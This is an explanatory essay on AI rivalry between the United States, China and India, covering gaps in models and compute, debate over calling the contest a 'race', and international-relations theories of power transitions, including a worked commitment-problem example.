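# Rivalry and cooperation between leading and rising powers in artificial intelligence

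## Who leads in AI, who is catching up, and by how much?

Artificial intelligence (AI) is software that does things people once had to do, such as writing, programming or translating. American and Chinese companies build nearly all of the strongest systems, with the Americans ahead and the Chinese close behind. India builds far fewer top systems, though its researchers publish a great deal and its companies have begun to release their own models. How the three governments treat one another over AI depends partly on how large they think the gaps between their countries are.

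In international relations, a *leading power* is the state ahead in a technology or in overall strength. Many scholars call it a "dominant power" or "hegemon" instead. A *rising power* is a state whose strength or technology is growing fast enough to narrow the leader's advantage. Both terms are relative, so a country can be a rising power compared with one neighbour and the leading power compared with another.

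*Competition* means that two sides want the same thing, such as a market or a scientific first, and each tries to get it before the other. It can be friendly. *Rivalry* is lasting competition in which each side treats the other as its main challenger and judges its own moves by their effect on that challenger. *Cooperation* means that the sides adjust their actions so that both gain something neither could get alone. Rivals can cooperate. In October 2026 the US Department of Energy announced that federal civilian agencies had to remove the products of DeepSeek, a Chinese AI developer, from their systems. The same month, the American chip firm Qualcomm and China's Huawei agreed to license each other's patents in computing and AI, according to the Chinese party newspaper Global Times (2026).

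A country can also lead in one part of AI and trail in another. No country comes first in all six of these areas: model quality, compute (the processing power that trains and runs models), adoption by people and businesses, research, talent, and influence over technical standards.

### The best models

An AI model is a program whose behaviour depends on billions of numbers, called parameters or weights, which its developers set by training it on data. The leading American companies mostly keep their models *closed*, meaning they sell access but keep the weights private. Several leading Chinese developers publish their weights, so anyone can download and run these *open-weight* models. Much of the evidence on China's position therefore comes from comparing open and closed models.

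*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, by the machine-learning researcher Sebastian Raschka (3 December 2026), gives the most recent estimate of how far open-weight models, which anyone can download, trail closed ones. It measures the time since a publicly available closed model first matched a given open model's score on an index compiled by the testing firm Artificial Analysis. The best open model, Kimi K3.1 Pro from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, scored 337, a level Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 93 days earlier. Fable 5.1's successor, Fable 5.2, scored 368. The best American open model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind the closed leaders, which puts China about three months ahead of the United States in open-weight models.

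In cybersecurity, where models are tested on finding and exploiting weaknesses in software, the lag is longer. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, a running list of findings by a research group that tracks AI trends, puts it at six to seven months as of October 2026 for GLM-5.3, a model from the Chinese company Z.ai. The British government's AI Security Institute found a somewhat smaller gap with its own tests. Its *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* gives four to seven months for two Chinese models, DeepSeek V4-Pro and the older GLM-5.2, compared with six to ten months through most of 2025.

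The gap between American and Chinese AI models looks tiny on the measure newspapers quote most often. The *AI Index Report 2026*, a yearly survey from Stanford University's HAI institute, put the top American model 2.7 percent ahead of the top Chinese one in March 2026. The scores come from Arena, a website where people compare answers from two models and vote for the better one. Arena converts the votes into ratings like those of chess players. Claude Opus 4.6 had 1,503 points and ByteDance's Dola-Seed-2.0 Preview had 1,464.

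### Why the figures differ

A percentage is a poor way to express a gap in chess-style ratings, because the zero point of the scale is arbitrary. Adding 1,000 points to every model's rating would shrink the gap from 2.7 percent to 1.6 percent without changing the models. The difference of 39 points is meaningful. Under the standard chess formula, it gives the stronger model an expected share of the votes of 1 / (1 + 10^(−39/400)), or about 56 in 100, and the Chinese model the other 44. Many everyday requests probably don't need the best model, so votes on them will show little difference between two good ones. Stanford HAI also cites research suggesting that a high place on Arena may partly reflect adaptation to the site.

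The gap is better measured in months, but what a month's lag means depends on how fast the leader is improving. Mozilla, the nonprofit behind the Firefox browser, fitted a curve to data on how long a task models can complete half the time, with length measured by how long the task takes a human expert. According to Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind*, Mozilla put open models about 4.4 months behind closed ones and found that the closed models' task length doubles every 5.5 months. At that rate, the best closed models can handle tasks roughly 1.7 times as long as open models can.

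This kind of lag also depends on the date it is measured, since it grows by a day every day until the next release cuts it. Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when its weights came out on 4 November and 93 days behind on 3 December, though the model had not changed. Averaging over many months smooths this out. Epoch AI found a mean lag of four months on its general index for the period from January 2026, which it likened to the gap between OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5.

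The estimates also cover different models. The Arena figure compares the best Chinese model of any kind with the best American one, while the figures in months leave out Chinese models with private weights. None of the estimates includes unreleased models, and Raschka notes that labs may have reached the same scores earlier with such models.

Estimates in months are the most reliable, and they put the Chinese lag on released models at roughly three to seven months, closer to three for general ability and closer to seven for cybersecurity. Policy can depend on the size of this gap. Dario Amodei, who heads Anthropic, argues that democracies can slow AI development only by as much as their companies lead Chinese ones. Zilan Qian, in *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, asked people in Washington how large a lead would be enough and got no clear answer.

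### Compute

The American lead in compute is far wider. Analysts measure compute in H100-equivalents, dividing a chip's peak operations per second at 8-bit precision by the figure for the H100, an AI chip from the American company Nvidia. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* describes this method.

Huawei's data centre at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, is among the largest in China. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) estimates that it has 81,000 H100-equivalents and 170 megawatts of power for computing. That is 7 percent of the capacity of the world's largest site, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, according to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* (November 2026). Xataka's *China tiene la energía, pero no los chips* explains that Epoch's analysts measured the cooling equipment in satellite images, used its capacity to work out how much power the buildings could draw, and then estimated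 the chips inside from Huawei's sales. Nvidia's newest chips do about 2.5 times as much work as Huawei's for the same electricity. China generates about twice as much electricity as the United States, but it cannot turn that advantage into compute without more and better chips.

The seven percent figure compares two building sites, and the national gap is smaller by Epoch AI's estimate. Epoch puts 72 percent of all the AI compute that companies have installed since 2022 in the United States and about 10 percent in China, a ratio of about seven to one. The Institute for Progress, a Washington think-tank, estimates the American advantage in training compute at about sixteen to one, according to ServerNews' *Китай обходит санкции США через облака*.

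All of these estimates are rough, because part of China's supply is abroad or hidden. Hindustan Times' *America’s new chip controls will hit China’s AI industry hard* cites the same think-tank's claim that Chinese companies rent nearly a quarter of their compute remotely and get another fifth from smuggled chips. Epoch's own estimate of smuggling through 2025 ranges from 290,000 to 1.6 million H100-equivalents.

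China is only months behind the United States despite having much less compute. To explain this, the Institute for Progress stresses distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. Distillation spares a follower some of the leader's expense. Beijing rejects the American charge that Chinese developers do this aggressively and maliciously. DeepSeek has also shown that careful engineering can produce a strong model with a fraction of the usual compute. But companies also need compute to serve customers and try out new ideas, and Qian reports that shortages leave researchers in China less free to experiment. The American advantage is vulnerable too, because one Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes almost every leading AI chip.

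### Adoption, talent and standards

Which country leads in AI adoption depends on whether one measures use or revenue. OpenRouter is a marketplace through which software developers send requests to hundreds of models. By Mozilla's count, Chinese companies had built seven of the ten most used models on OpenRouter in August 2026. Yet closed models, which are mostly American, took 96 percent of the marketplace's revenue between May and September 2025. Epoch AI estimates that China's six leading AI firms together earn about a tenth of the combined AI revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic. Price explains some of the gap between use and revenue. In autumn 2026, DeepSeek's V4 Pro cost $3.96 per million output tokens (the word fragments that models produce), while Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 cost $20. OpenRouter's customers are developers who can switch models easily, so its rankings are weak evidence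 of what the general public uses.

Chen Jing of the Technology and Strategy Research Institute in Beijing told the Global Times that the United States has the advantage in advanced chips, foundation models and capital, while China has a large market, a broad industrial system and many places to apply the technology. This view is common in China.

The United States has more AI researchers and developers than any other country, and many of them came from China. Qian cites research that tracked 100 Chinese-origin AI researchers at American institutions in 2019 and found 87 still at American institutions in 2025. The future supply of talent is less certain. Stanford HAI reports that the number of AI researchers and developers moving to the United States has fallen by 89 percent since 2017, and by 80 percent in the last year alone.

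Influence over standards, the technical rules that let products from different makers work together, is the hardest of the six to measure. Companies from both countries are writing rules for AI agents, programs that carry out tasks by themselves. In October 2026 the Agentic AI Foundation, part of the Linux Foundation, took on projects from both OpenAI and Alibaba. This limited evidence does not put either country clearly ahead.

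### India, and China's two positions

Counts that include India show that the three countries are in different positions. The compute shares below come from Epoch AI, and the other figures come from Stanford HAI.

| Measure | United States | China | India |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI compute installed since 2022 | 72% | about 10% | part of the remaining 18% |
| Notable AI models, 2025 | 50 | 30 | not listed |
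| AI publications, 2024 | 7.3% | 17.8% | 7.6% |
| Papers among the 100 most cited, 2024 | 46 | 41 | 4 |
| AI patents granted, 2024 | 12.1% | 74.2% | 0.4% |
| GitHub AI projects with at least 10 stars, 2025 | 31.7% | 11.0% | 5.2% |

Several of these rows are easy to misread. The publication shares cover only English-language work, and Stanford HAI could not assign a country to 39 percent of it. Patent totals favor countries that file many patents, but American patents receive 52 percent of the citations that later AI patents make, against 30 percent for Chinese ones. GitHub is a site where programmers share code, and its stars are a rough sign of interest. The count understates China because many Chinese programmers use domestic sites instead.

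India publishes slightly more AI research than the United States and has a sizeable community of programmers, but few of its papers reach the top hundred. Its models are recent and fairly small. *A Dream of Spring for Open-Weight LLMs* (Raschka, 2026) lists two that the Indian company Sarvam released in March 2026, with 30 billion and 105 billion parameters. A month earlier, China's Ant Group had released models with a trillion parameters.

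Compute is the tightest limit. India shares the remaining 18 percent of the world's AI compute with Europe, Japan, the Gulf states and everyone else. The IndiaAI Mission, a public programme that offers researchers and start-ups subsidised computing, had gathered about 38,000 AI chips by late 2025, according to the Indian government. Huawei's Horinger site alone holds about 113,000, though the types of chip differ.

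China is therefore both a rising and a leading power. It is months behind the United States on models and much further behind on chips, but already ahead in papers and patents. It leads India, and the research gap between them is wider than the one between the United States and China. Of the most-cited papers, the United States has 46, China 41 and India 4. It is less clear whether India is catching up. Its presence on GitHub is still growing while China's share has been flat since 2019, but open-source projects are a small part of the gap. Chinese officials who object to American limits on what China may buy must also decide how much Chinese technology India may have.

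## Is "race" the right word for the US-China contest?

In Washington the usual word is "race". The Trump administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 is titled *Winning the Race*, and its first sentence puts the United States "in a race to achieve global dominance" in AI. The plan also compares the contest to the space race, which the United States won. Democrats use similar language. Chuck Schumer, the Senate Democratic leader, warned that if America falls behind China on AI, "we will fall behind everywhere". Arbel and Tokson (2026) collect these statements in *The AI Race Isn't Real* to argue against them.

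In a race, the runners normally head for the same finish line and only one wins. If the contest between the United States and China lacks those features, a government that plans for a race may be planning for the wrong thing.

### The competing descriptions

"Arms race" is the most alarming of the alternatives. Pete Hegseth, who runs the Pentagon, says of military AI that "speed wins". In 2024 a commission that advises Congress on China proposed a programme like the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, to acquire artificial general intelligence (AGI). AGI means AI that can do most mental work at least as well as people.

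Reports from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think-tank, disagree about whether to compare AI competition to a race. *The Algorithms of August* (2018) says AI is more like electricity or the combustion engine than a weapon, so many countries will run many separate arms races. *Killer Apps* (2019) says the arms-race story is mistaken about where the danger lies. *Promethean Rivalry* (2025) likens the contest to both the nuclear arms race and the space race. The space comparison is mainly about prestige. The first Soviet satellite and the American Moon landing brought neither country a direct military or economic benefit, but people around the world took them as signs of which political system worked better.

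"New Cold War" is a broader label that covers the whole relationship. During Trump's first term, *US-China relations in the age of artificial intelligence*, from the Washington think-tank Brookings, noted "near-daily" comparisons with the Cold War and argued that they hid more than they explained. For example, it said, they hid the fact that AI was also widening both countries' lead over the rest of the world.

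Chinese officials object above all to the idea of a *zero-sum* contest, in which every gain for one side is a loss for the other. In August 2026, as American officials pressed other countries to choose between American and Chinese AI, China's foreign ministry urged all parties to drop zero-sum thinking, according to Caixin's *Business Brief (Aug. 20)* (2026). A commentary in the Communist Party's mouthpiece warned against an "AI Iron Curtain" and called for competition and cooperation to coexist, according to South China Morning Post's *World does not want AI iron curtain*. Beijing has an interest in this argument, because the idea of a race helps Washington justify the limits on chip sales that China wants lifted. China also set itself a competitive goal in 2017, when it announced that it would become a global leader in AI by 2030.

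Chinese scholars give fuller descriptions of the contest. Chen Dingding and co-authors, writing in The Diplomat in March 2025, accept that there is a rivalry but argue that it can't be reduced to who leads, because developers in the two countries are building models for different purposes and talent, data and regulation all affect the outcome. Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University's Center for International Security and Strategy, writing in *Beyond the AI Race* (2026), describes competition combined with interdependence, citing the supply chains, researchers and open-source software that still cross the border.

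Kevin Xu, who writes a newsletter on technology and geopolitics, prefers "co-opetition", a business term for rivals who also cooperate. In Interconnected's *From Race to Co-opetition*, he calls his own earlier use of "race" lazy. He writes that the companies compete fiercely while researchers still work together. In one American study covering 2022 to 2024, 12 percent of the AI papers had authors from both countries. Each side also builds on the other's published models. Chinese start-ups used Meta's Llama, and American companies such as Airbnb now use Chinese models.

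Two prominent Americans have also turned against the word. Ryan Hass, in Brookings' *How will AI influence US-China relations in the next 5 years?*, expects the two countries to be "running side-by-side" for years, with neither gaining a decisive edge. Jake Sullivan, Joe Biden's national security adviser, once defended limits on chip exports as a way to keep "as large a lead as possible". But in the Foreign Affairs essay *The Tech High Ground*, Sullivan (2026) calls the picture of a race to a finish line "misleading and counterproductive". He wants the United States to hold lasting advantages in industry, military technology and the digital systems other countries use, while keeping relations with China stable. He still wants to prevail and still supports the chip limits, so giving up the word does not commit anyone to a softer policy.

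### Is there a finish line?

The space race ended when an astronaut stood on the Moon. Arbel and Tokson find no comparable endpoint in AI, where each side keeps adding abilities and a lead in released models can shrink with the rival's next release. Henrietta Levin of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think-tank, also compares AI to a space race, but a long one with successive milestones. She told Gulf News that some people in Washington nevertheless fear "lock-in", a moment when one side makes a breakthrough that settles the contest (Dayanand, *What the US–China race for AI dominance means for energy security*).

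The fear rests on a possible *intelligence explosion*. Once AI systems are good enough to do AI research, they could help build better systems, which would be better still at the research. The country ahead when this began might gain a permanent lead. In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) think the early stages of an intelligence explosion may already be under way, because AI agents now do so much of the programming that goes into new AI.

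Arbel and Tokson doubt that the leader would pull away. They point to scaling laws, which relate the resources that go into a model to its measured performance. On their reading the returns are logarithmic, so each tenfold increase in compute brings roughly the same improvement. If the United States has seven times China's compute, as Epoch AI's figures suggest, its advantage would equal about 0.85 of one such improvement, because the base-10 logarithm of seven is about 0.85. The advantage would stay that size if both countries multiplied their compute by a hundred, and China would not catch up until the ratio changed.

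This calculation leaves out better algorithms, which automated researchers would presumably develop faster. Arbel and Tokson reply that chips, factories and electricity would then limit progress, and that a rival would catch up once its own systems started improving themselves. That may be right, but a rival that starts a few months later could be far behind if progress in those months is very fast. Whether the race has a finish line therefore depends on a forecast about automated research, and that forecast is much harder to dismiss than it was a few years ago.

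### Can only one side have the prize?

Knowledge about how to build AI spreads quickly. OpenAI released o1, its first model to work through problems at length before answering, in September 2024 and kept its methods private. DeepSeek released a comparable model, R1, four months later. Arbel and Tokson think the release of o1 itself helped, because it showed competitors that the approach worked. A leader that speeds up can therefore speed up its rival too. Abiri (2025) makes a similar point in *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, reporting that the performance gap between American and Chinese models fell from nine percent to two in thirteen months. The gap did narrow, although percentages are a poor measure of it for the reasons given earlier about chess-style ratings.

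Some technological leads do last. Arbel and Tokson give the examples of stealth aircraft and the machines that use extreme ultraviolet light to print the finest circuits on chips. Both depend on expensive factories and on skills that engineers learn by doing, which a rival can't copy from a published paper. This is consistent with China being close behind the United States in models but far behind in compute.

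Whether the US and China are in a commercial race depends on what counts as winning. One company or country is unlikely to take the whole market, because customers can switch between models easily and a model does not become much more useful when more people use it. David Sacks, formerly Trump's adviser on AI, defined victory as a world that runs on American rather than Chinese technology. By that definition, one side's gain in market share is the other's loss, though a third country can buy chips from one side and download models from the other.

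Control over essential supplies is closer to a prize that only one country can win. China makes more than 70 percent of the world's lithium-ion batteries, and during trade disputes it has cut off exports of processed rare earths, metals used in magnets. Sullivan argues that Beijing is deliberately seeking this control because other countries' economies and armed forces depend on the supplies.

Military strength is relative to an opponent's. The former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner argues that *superintelligence*, AI far more capable than any person, would give its owner a decisive economic and military advantage. Arbel and Tokson answer that such an advantage would be temporary unless the winner used it to conquer or permanently disable the loser. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, also doubt that winning would allow complete domination. If these critics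 are right, a country could secure the large, exclusive prize only through war or a credible threat of war, and American officials who speak of winning seldom mention this.

### Are both countries running for the same thing?

Levin thinks the United States and China are pursuing different goals. In the United States she sees a race towards AGI, an ambitious and abstract goal that deep capital markets can finance. In China she sees a push to apply existing AI to every part of the economy, daily life and the military as quickly as possible. Chinese leaders hope this will lift the country out of the middle-income trap, in which growth stalls before a country becomes rich.

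Chinese policy documents mostly support her. The AI+ Initiative, the government's main AI plan, does not mention AGI, according to Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*. The Five-Year Plan of March 2026 promises only to "explore development paths" towards it. Nor has Beijing gathered the country's compute in one place, which a state project to build AGI would probably require. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a Cambridge researcher, and Kristy Loke wrote in The Wire China in 2025 that there is a race to AGI, but that it is between American companies. Colin Kahl, a former Pentagon official, argues similarly in *The Myth of the AI Race* (Foreign Affairs, 2026) that the two countries are not converging on the same path to leadership.

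Levin's contrast fits American companies better than the American government. Sriram Krishnan, a White House adviser on AI, has called the idea of imminent AGI a distraction, and the Action Plan focuses on spreading American technology widely. Rendall and colleagues add that Washington has repeatedly loosened its limits on the chips China may buy, which a government set on winning a race to AGI would be unlikely to do.

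The contrast also oversimplifies the aims of Chinese companies. The heads of DeepSeek, Alibaba and Zhipu (now Z.ai) have all said they want to build AGI, but they have much less money than their American rivals. Zhipu has raised about $2 billion, while Microsoft alone has put $13 billion into OpenAI. Kwan Yee Ng of Concordia AI, a safety consultancy in Beijing, thinks it would make little sense for Chinese developers to put everything into scaling when they have fewer advanced chips and less capital. If these shortages are why they concentrate on applications, their priorities could change once chips become plentiful.

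"Race" is therefore a fair word for the leading companies' efforts to release the best model first. It describes the two governments less well, because they have overlapping goals, including military strength, foreign customers and influence over rules, and weigh them differently. *Rivalry*, as defined earlier, covers both the companies and the governments without assuming that the contest has an end point.

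### Does the word itself do harm?

Critics have worried about the word "race" since before ChatGPT. In *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage*, Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2018) observed that talk of an AI race was spreading and thought it partly reflected real changes, such as China's 2017 AI plan. They distinguished the risks of such talk from those of an actual race. Either might lead developers to cut corners on safety and move governments closer to conflict, but talk can do this even when nobody is racing yet.

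According to Xiao, officials who see AI as something to win may put speed first and find it politically awkward to share information about dangers. Each side may then read the other's precautions as hostile moves and respond in kind. International relations scholars call this a *security dilemma*, in which steps one state takes for its own safety make another feel less safe. Xiao also describes the danger, specific to AI, that a suspicious government may mistake a malfunction for a deliberate attack and have little time to check.

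By 2025 Ó hÉigeartaigh had gone further, concluding in *The Most Dangerous Fiction* that the story of China racing the United States to superintelligence "is almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors". Rendall and colleagues quote this passage with approval, though they accept that some of these actors believe the story. If Beijing comes to believe it too, it may feel forced to start racing.

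American companies have found the idea of a race useful. In 2017 Sam Altman of OpenAI told intelligence officials that China had begun a "Manhattan Project" for AGI and that OpenAI needed billions in public money, according to a New Yorker report that Transformer cites. One official later decided that this was a sales pitch. In 2024 a website paid for by the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz warned that a California bill on safety testing would "let China take the lead on AI". The Transformer article draws on a paper that its writer co-wrote with Ó hÉigeartaigh and others, so it is not independent support for his view. Transformer also discloses that its main funder supported some of the policy organisations it describes.

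Abiri examines one use of the race story, the claim that a country must give up safety rules to win, which he calls the "Regulation Sacrifice." Without disputing the race itself, he says the sacrifice makes sense only if it produces a lasting lead, rules slow companies down a great deal, and the extra speed makes the country safer. He thinks none of these is true, because leads disappear within months, clear rules can encourage investment by reducing uncertainty, and weaker oversight also makes dangerous abilities available to adversaries. His point about investment is the least certain, because much of the research on regulation and innovation concerns environmental rules and may not apply to AI.

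Calling the contest a race does not always determine policy. In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a ten-year ban on state regulation of AI after supporters warned that China would win without it, but the ban did not become law. In 2026 US officials still spoke of a race, while the two governments were also considering official talks on AI.

It is also unclear how much the language affects ordinary people's views. The most direct evidence is a survey experiment that the research group GovAI published in January 2019 as part of a survey of about 2,000 American adults. In the experiment, described in GovAI's *AI policy and U.S.-China relations*, everyone first read that leading analysts believed an AI arms race between the United States and China was beginning. Some read nothing more, while the others read one of three short news articles, assigned at random. In the first, a National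 Security Council official wanted heavy investment to stay ahead of China. In the second, Elon Musk warned that the race could raise the risk of a catastrophic war. The third combined a similar warning with Stephen Hawking's appeal to use AI for the good of all people.

Respondents then rated their agreement with two statements. One favoured more spending on military AI even if it made the arms race worse, and the other favoured working hard to cooperate with China even if it meant giving up some American advantages. Musk's warning reduced agreement with military spending by 27 percent, which probably means a lower average rating and not 27 percent fewer supporters. The other two articles had little effect on support for military spending, and none of the three did much to change support for cooperation.

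The experiment could not isolate the effect of the word, because even people who read no article had just heard that an arms race was beginning. But it suggests that a call to beat China adds little once people have heard about a race, while a warning about the race can reduce support for racing. Respondents also saw no conflict between the two policies, as their answers to the two statements were almost unrelated, with a correlation of −0.05.

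Later polls gave mixed results, depending on the question. In spring 2025, RAND's *Majority of Americans See U.S. Leadership in AI as Crucial, Survey Finds* (2025) asked 2,000 Americans how important it was for their country to lead in AI, and 72 percent rated it at least 6 out of 10. RAND's two main questions did not mention any trade-off. Change Research's *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)* did so in April 2026, and a majority of voters preferred stricter rules even if China might take the lead. Neither poll was an experiment, so neither shows what caused these views. The evidence that race talk does harm is stronger for lobbying and official policy than for public opinion.

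### A real competition under any name

Supporters of a hard line can accept much of this and still argue that the competition exists, whatever people call it, and many critics of the race story agree that it does. Ó hÉigeartaigh and Loke consider competition between the two countries inevitable for now, and Patricia Kim, in the same Brookings collection as Hass, calls the AI rivalry "real and consequential". Scholars who believe in the Thucydides Trap, the idea that a leading and a rising power tend towards conflict, would not expect a change of vocabulary to help much either.

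*Promethean Rivalry*, a CNAS report, draws the strongest conclusion, recommending that the United States extend its lead as far as possible. Its reasons are that the contest is already under way, that Beijing is unlikely to cooperate seriously, and that near-equal strength would be dangerous because the two countries would push each other to lower their standards. Yet the report also notes how quickly the United States lost its decisive nuclear advantage over the Soviet Union. If an AI lead is equally short-lived, Washington will have to deal with a near-equal China anyway.

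A few scholars think rapid AI development could make the world safer. In Perry World House's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), Sarah Kreps argues that developing AGI faster could make relations between the powers more stable.

None of this shows that speed is the best choice for either country. As the research group AI Impacts points out, many people may be building AI very fast even if going fast isn't the best choice for each of them. They could all be rushing by mistake if they are wrong about the benefits of winning or the risks along the way. Babic and Wong (2026), in *Countries must move beyond seeing AI as a race*, think the contest is closer to a stag hunt, a game in which each side prefers to cooperate as long as it expects the other to do the same. To justify racing, CNAS would have to show that the United States does better by speeding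 up even if China would be willing to slow down.

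## Why do many theories expect a leading and a rising power to clash?

Many scholars of international relations think that a shift in power between two states can cause conflict by itself. They disagree about which state is likely to start it. Some expect the rising power to attack an international order it dislikes once it is strong enough. Others expect the leading power to act first, while it still has the advantage. In the case of the United States and China, they disagree partly about whether to worry more about Chinese ambition or American fear.

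### Power transition theory

In the textbook *World Politics* (1958), the political scientist A.F.K. Organski introduced what is now called *power transition theory*. He thought the danger of war was greatest when two states were nearly equal, because a state far ahead doesn't need to fight and its rivals don't dare to. Many people believed instead that an even balance of power kept the peace, because neither side could be confident of winning.

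Organski pictured the world as a pyramid, with one dominant power at the top, a few great powers below it and weaker states below them. The dominant power has done the most to shape the rules on matters such as trade and borders, and it and its allies gain the most from them. But countries industrialise at different times, so their ranks change. In this theory, a country's power comes from its population, its economic productivity and its government's ability to raise and use resources, so a populous country that develops late can approach the top within a few decades. Its leaders then have the means to change the rules, and the risk of war is greatest if they also want to change them because they are dissatisfied with their country's place.

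Without that dissatisfaction, one power can overtake another peacefully. The American economy passed Britain's in the late nineteenth century without a war between them. Power transition theorists argue that this was because the United States was broadly content with the order Britain had built, while imperial Germany, which gained on Britain a little later, was not.

Organski and Jacek Kugler tested the theory in *The War Ledger* (1980). In their small sample of cases among the strongest states, major wars occurred only where one country was overtaking another, but about half of the overtakings passed without war.

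Nobody has found a good way to measure dissatisfaction. Even J. Patrick Rhamey, who defends the theory, concedes that its supporters have not fully solved this problem, according to *Roundtable XII-2* (DiCicco, Chong and colleagues, 2020), a set of scholarly reviews of a book by the political scientist Steve Chan. Researchers who infer a country's dissatisfaction from its decision to go to war assume what they set out to explain. Chan also disputes the idea that rising powers want change while leading powers defend the rules. He found the evidence that Beijing wants to overturn the existing order inconclusive, and thought the United States during Donald Trump's first administration was far more eager to change it.

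Other scholars question when such clashes are likely. Michael Beckley argued in 2023 that rising powers have often become aggressive after their growth slowed and they realised that they would not catch up. One of his examples is Russia's seizure of Crimea in 2014. If Beckley is right, an American policy that convinced Beijing it could never catch up in AI might raise the risk of conflict.

Douglas Lemke extended the theory to regions, each with its own leading power, so it can also describe China and India. China's economy is several times the size of India's, so a war for leadership in Asia should be unlikely for now. Yet the two countries fought over their border in 1962, and soldiers died in another clash there in 2020. A wide gap in power did not prevent either fight, because both were over territory.

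### The Thucydides Trap

Graham Allison, a Harvard political scientist and former Pentagon official, popularized a simpler version of the argument, the Thucydides Trap. It is named after the ancient Greek historian who blamed the war between Athens and Sparta on Athens' growth and the fear it caused in Sparta. Allison puts more weight than Organski on the ruling power's fear, and does not require the challenger to be dissatisfied. Kugler, who reviewed Chan's book, complained that Allison had rebranded almost seventy years of other people's research.

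The Belfer Center's *Thucydides's Trap Case File* (2015) lists sixteen rivalries since the late fifteenth century in which a rising power threatened to displace a ruling one, and classifies twelve as ending in war. Graham Allison, who led the project, concluded that, judging by this record, war between the United States and China in the coming decades was more likely than not. He did not call it inevitable, and his book recommends ways to avoid it.

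In one of the peaceful cases, Spain's new claims after Columbus reached the Americas in 1492 threatened Portugal's lead in overseas trade. The pope drew a line through the Atlantic and gave Spain the new lands to the west. Portugal rejected it, so in 1494 the two crowns agreed to move the line further west and let Portugal keep its trade routes to Africa and India. Both wanted to avoid war because they were short of money and feared that the pope might expel them from the Church, whereas the United States and China have no authority above them that both need to please.

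The case file has several weaknesses as evidence about the odds of war. Twelve of the sixteen cases, or 75 percent, ended in war, but the sample is small. Even if the cases were independent and randomly chosen, the result would be consistent with an underlying rate of war anywhere from about 48 to 93 percent. The cases are also not independent, since the Habsburg family was on one side in three of the first four.

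The choice of cases is also open to doubt. The Belfer Center's *Resources and Methodology* says the team tried to include every case since 1500, which would rule out selection bias. But it also acknowledges that scholars have no agreed measure of national power, so the team relied on leading historians' judgement. Histories probably give more space to rivalries that ended in war than to ones that faded away. Graduate students and faculty at New York University who examined the project's methods noted that it never formally defines "rising" and "ruling". They would have preferred to measure the quality of relations between the two states, because tensions can do great damage without reaching the project's threshold of 1,000 deaths a year.

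Some of the wars are awkward examples of the trap. England fought the Dutch Republic several times between 1652 and 1674, but Dutch dominance at sea survived, according to the project itself. Sweden's war with the Habsburgs was part of the Thirty Years' War, which also involved religion and the interests of many other states. The side that started the fighting also varied. King Francis I of France, the ruling power, encouraged his allies to invade Habsburg lands, while the rising Ottomans and Swedes attacked first in their wars. Counting such different wars together gives a total of twelve but does not show why power shifts lead to war.

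In *The "Thucydides Trap" Does Not Explain Geopolitics*, Richard Hanania, a critic who favours a more restrained American foreign policy, quotes Allison's concession that the data set is too small for social scientists to draw laws from. Hanania also points out that China has overtaken Japan and Russia in economic output without a war. These are imperfect comparisons, because Japan had American protection and neither country led the world when China passed it. Allison's own list provides better evidence that conditions have changed. Its two cases since 1945, the Cold War and the rise of a reunified Germany, both ended without war between the rivals.

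The wider research on power transitions has a similar limitation. Xinru Ma and David Kang argue in *Beyond Power Transitions* (2024) that scholars have drawn nearly all their cases from Europe since the 1820s, and that this makes power transitions look like a more universal cause of war than they are.

Chan worries most that leaders who expect a trap will behave in ways that create one. The idea of a trap has reached policymakers. Allison briefed National Security Council staff at the White House in April 2017, and prominent Washington politicians have endorsed the concept, according to Yujia He and Richard Heeks in *Analysing the US-China "AI Cold War" Narrative*. This shows that the concept is popular, but not that it changed any particular decision.

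### The commitment problem

War is expensive, so two rational governments should be able to find a settlement that both prefer to fighting. *Rationalist Explanations for War* (Fearon, 1995) gives two reasons they sometimes fail. The first is that governments hide the truth about their strength or resolve, because bluffing can win them a better deal. The second is the *commitment problem*, in which one side can't credibly promise to keep a deal once it is stronger.

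Suppose two states want a prize, such as control of a market, that is worth 100 in each of two periods. If the leading power forces a confrontation now, it wins with probability 0.8, and a win secures the prize for both periods. By the second period the rising power has grown, and the leader's chance of winning is 0.5. A confrontation reduces the leader's payoff by 15.

Confronting now is worth 0.8 × 200 − 15 = 145 to the leader. If it waits, the rising power can give it at most the whole first-period prize, worth 100. In the second period, the leader could get 0.5 × 100 − 15 = 35 by confronting, so the rising power has no reason to give it more than 35. Waiting is therefore worth at most 135, so the leader confronts now.

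A deal that gave the leader 150 over the two periods and the rising power 50 would have been better for both than a confrontation. The leader would gain 5. The rising power would gain at least 10, because a 0.2 chance of winning 200 is worth only 40, even before subtracting its own costs. But to keep the deal, the rising power would have to hand over at least 50 in the second period, when it could get away with 35. The leader can see this in advance, so it does not believe the rising power's promise.

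If the leader's chance of winning a later war is 0.7 instead of 0.5, waiting is worth up to 100 + 55 = 155, and a peaceful deal becomes possible. The break-even chance is 0.6. Other changes to the example can also remove the leader's reason to act early.

| Situation | Confronting now | Waiting, at most | Leader's better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Later chance 0.5, cost 15 | 145 | 135 | Confront |
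| Later chance 0.7, cost 15 | 145 | 155 | Wait |
| Later chance 0.5, cost 15, but winning now secures only the first period | 100 | 135 | Wait |
| Later chance 0.5, cost 70 | 90 | 100 | Wait |

In the third case, confronting yields 65 in the first period, and the leader can still expect 35 in the second. In the fourth, the leader would lose by confronting later, so it may get nothing in the second period, but it still prefers the 100 it can have now.

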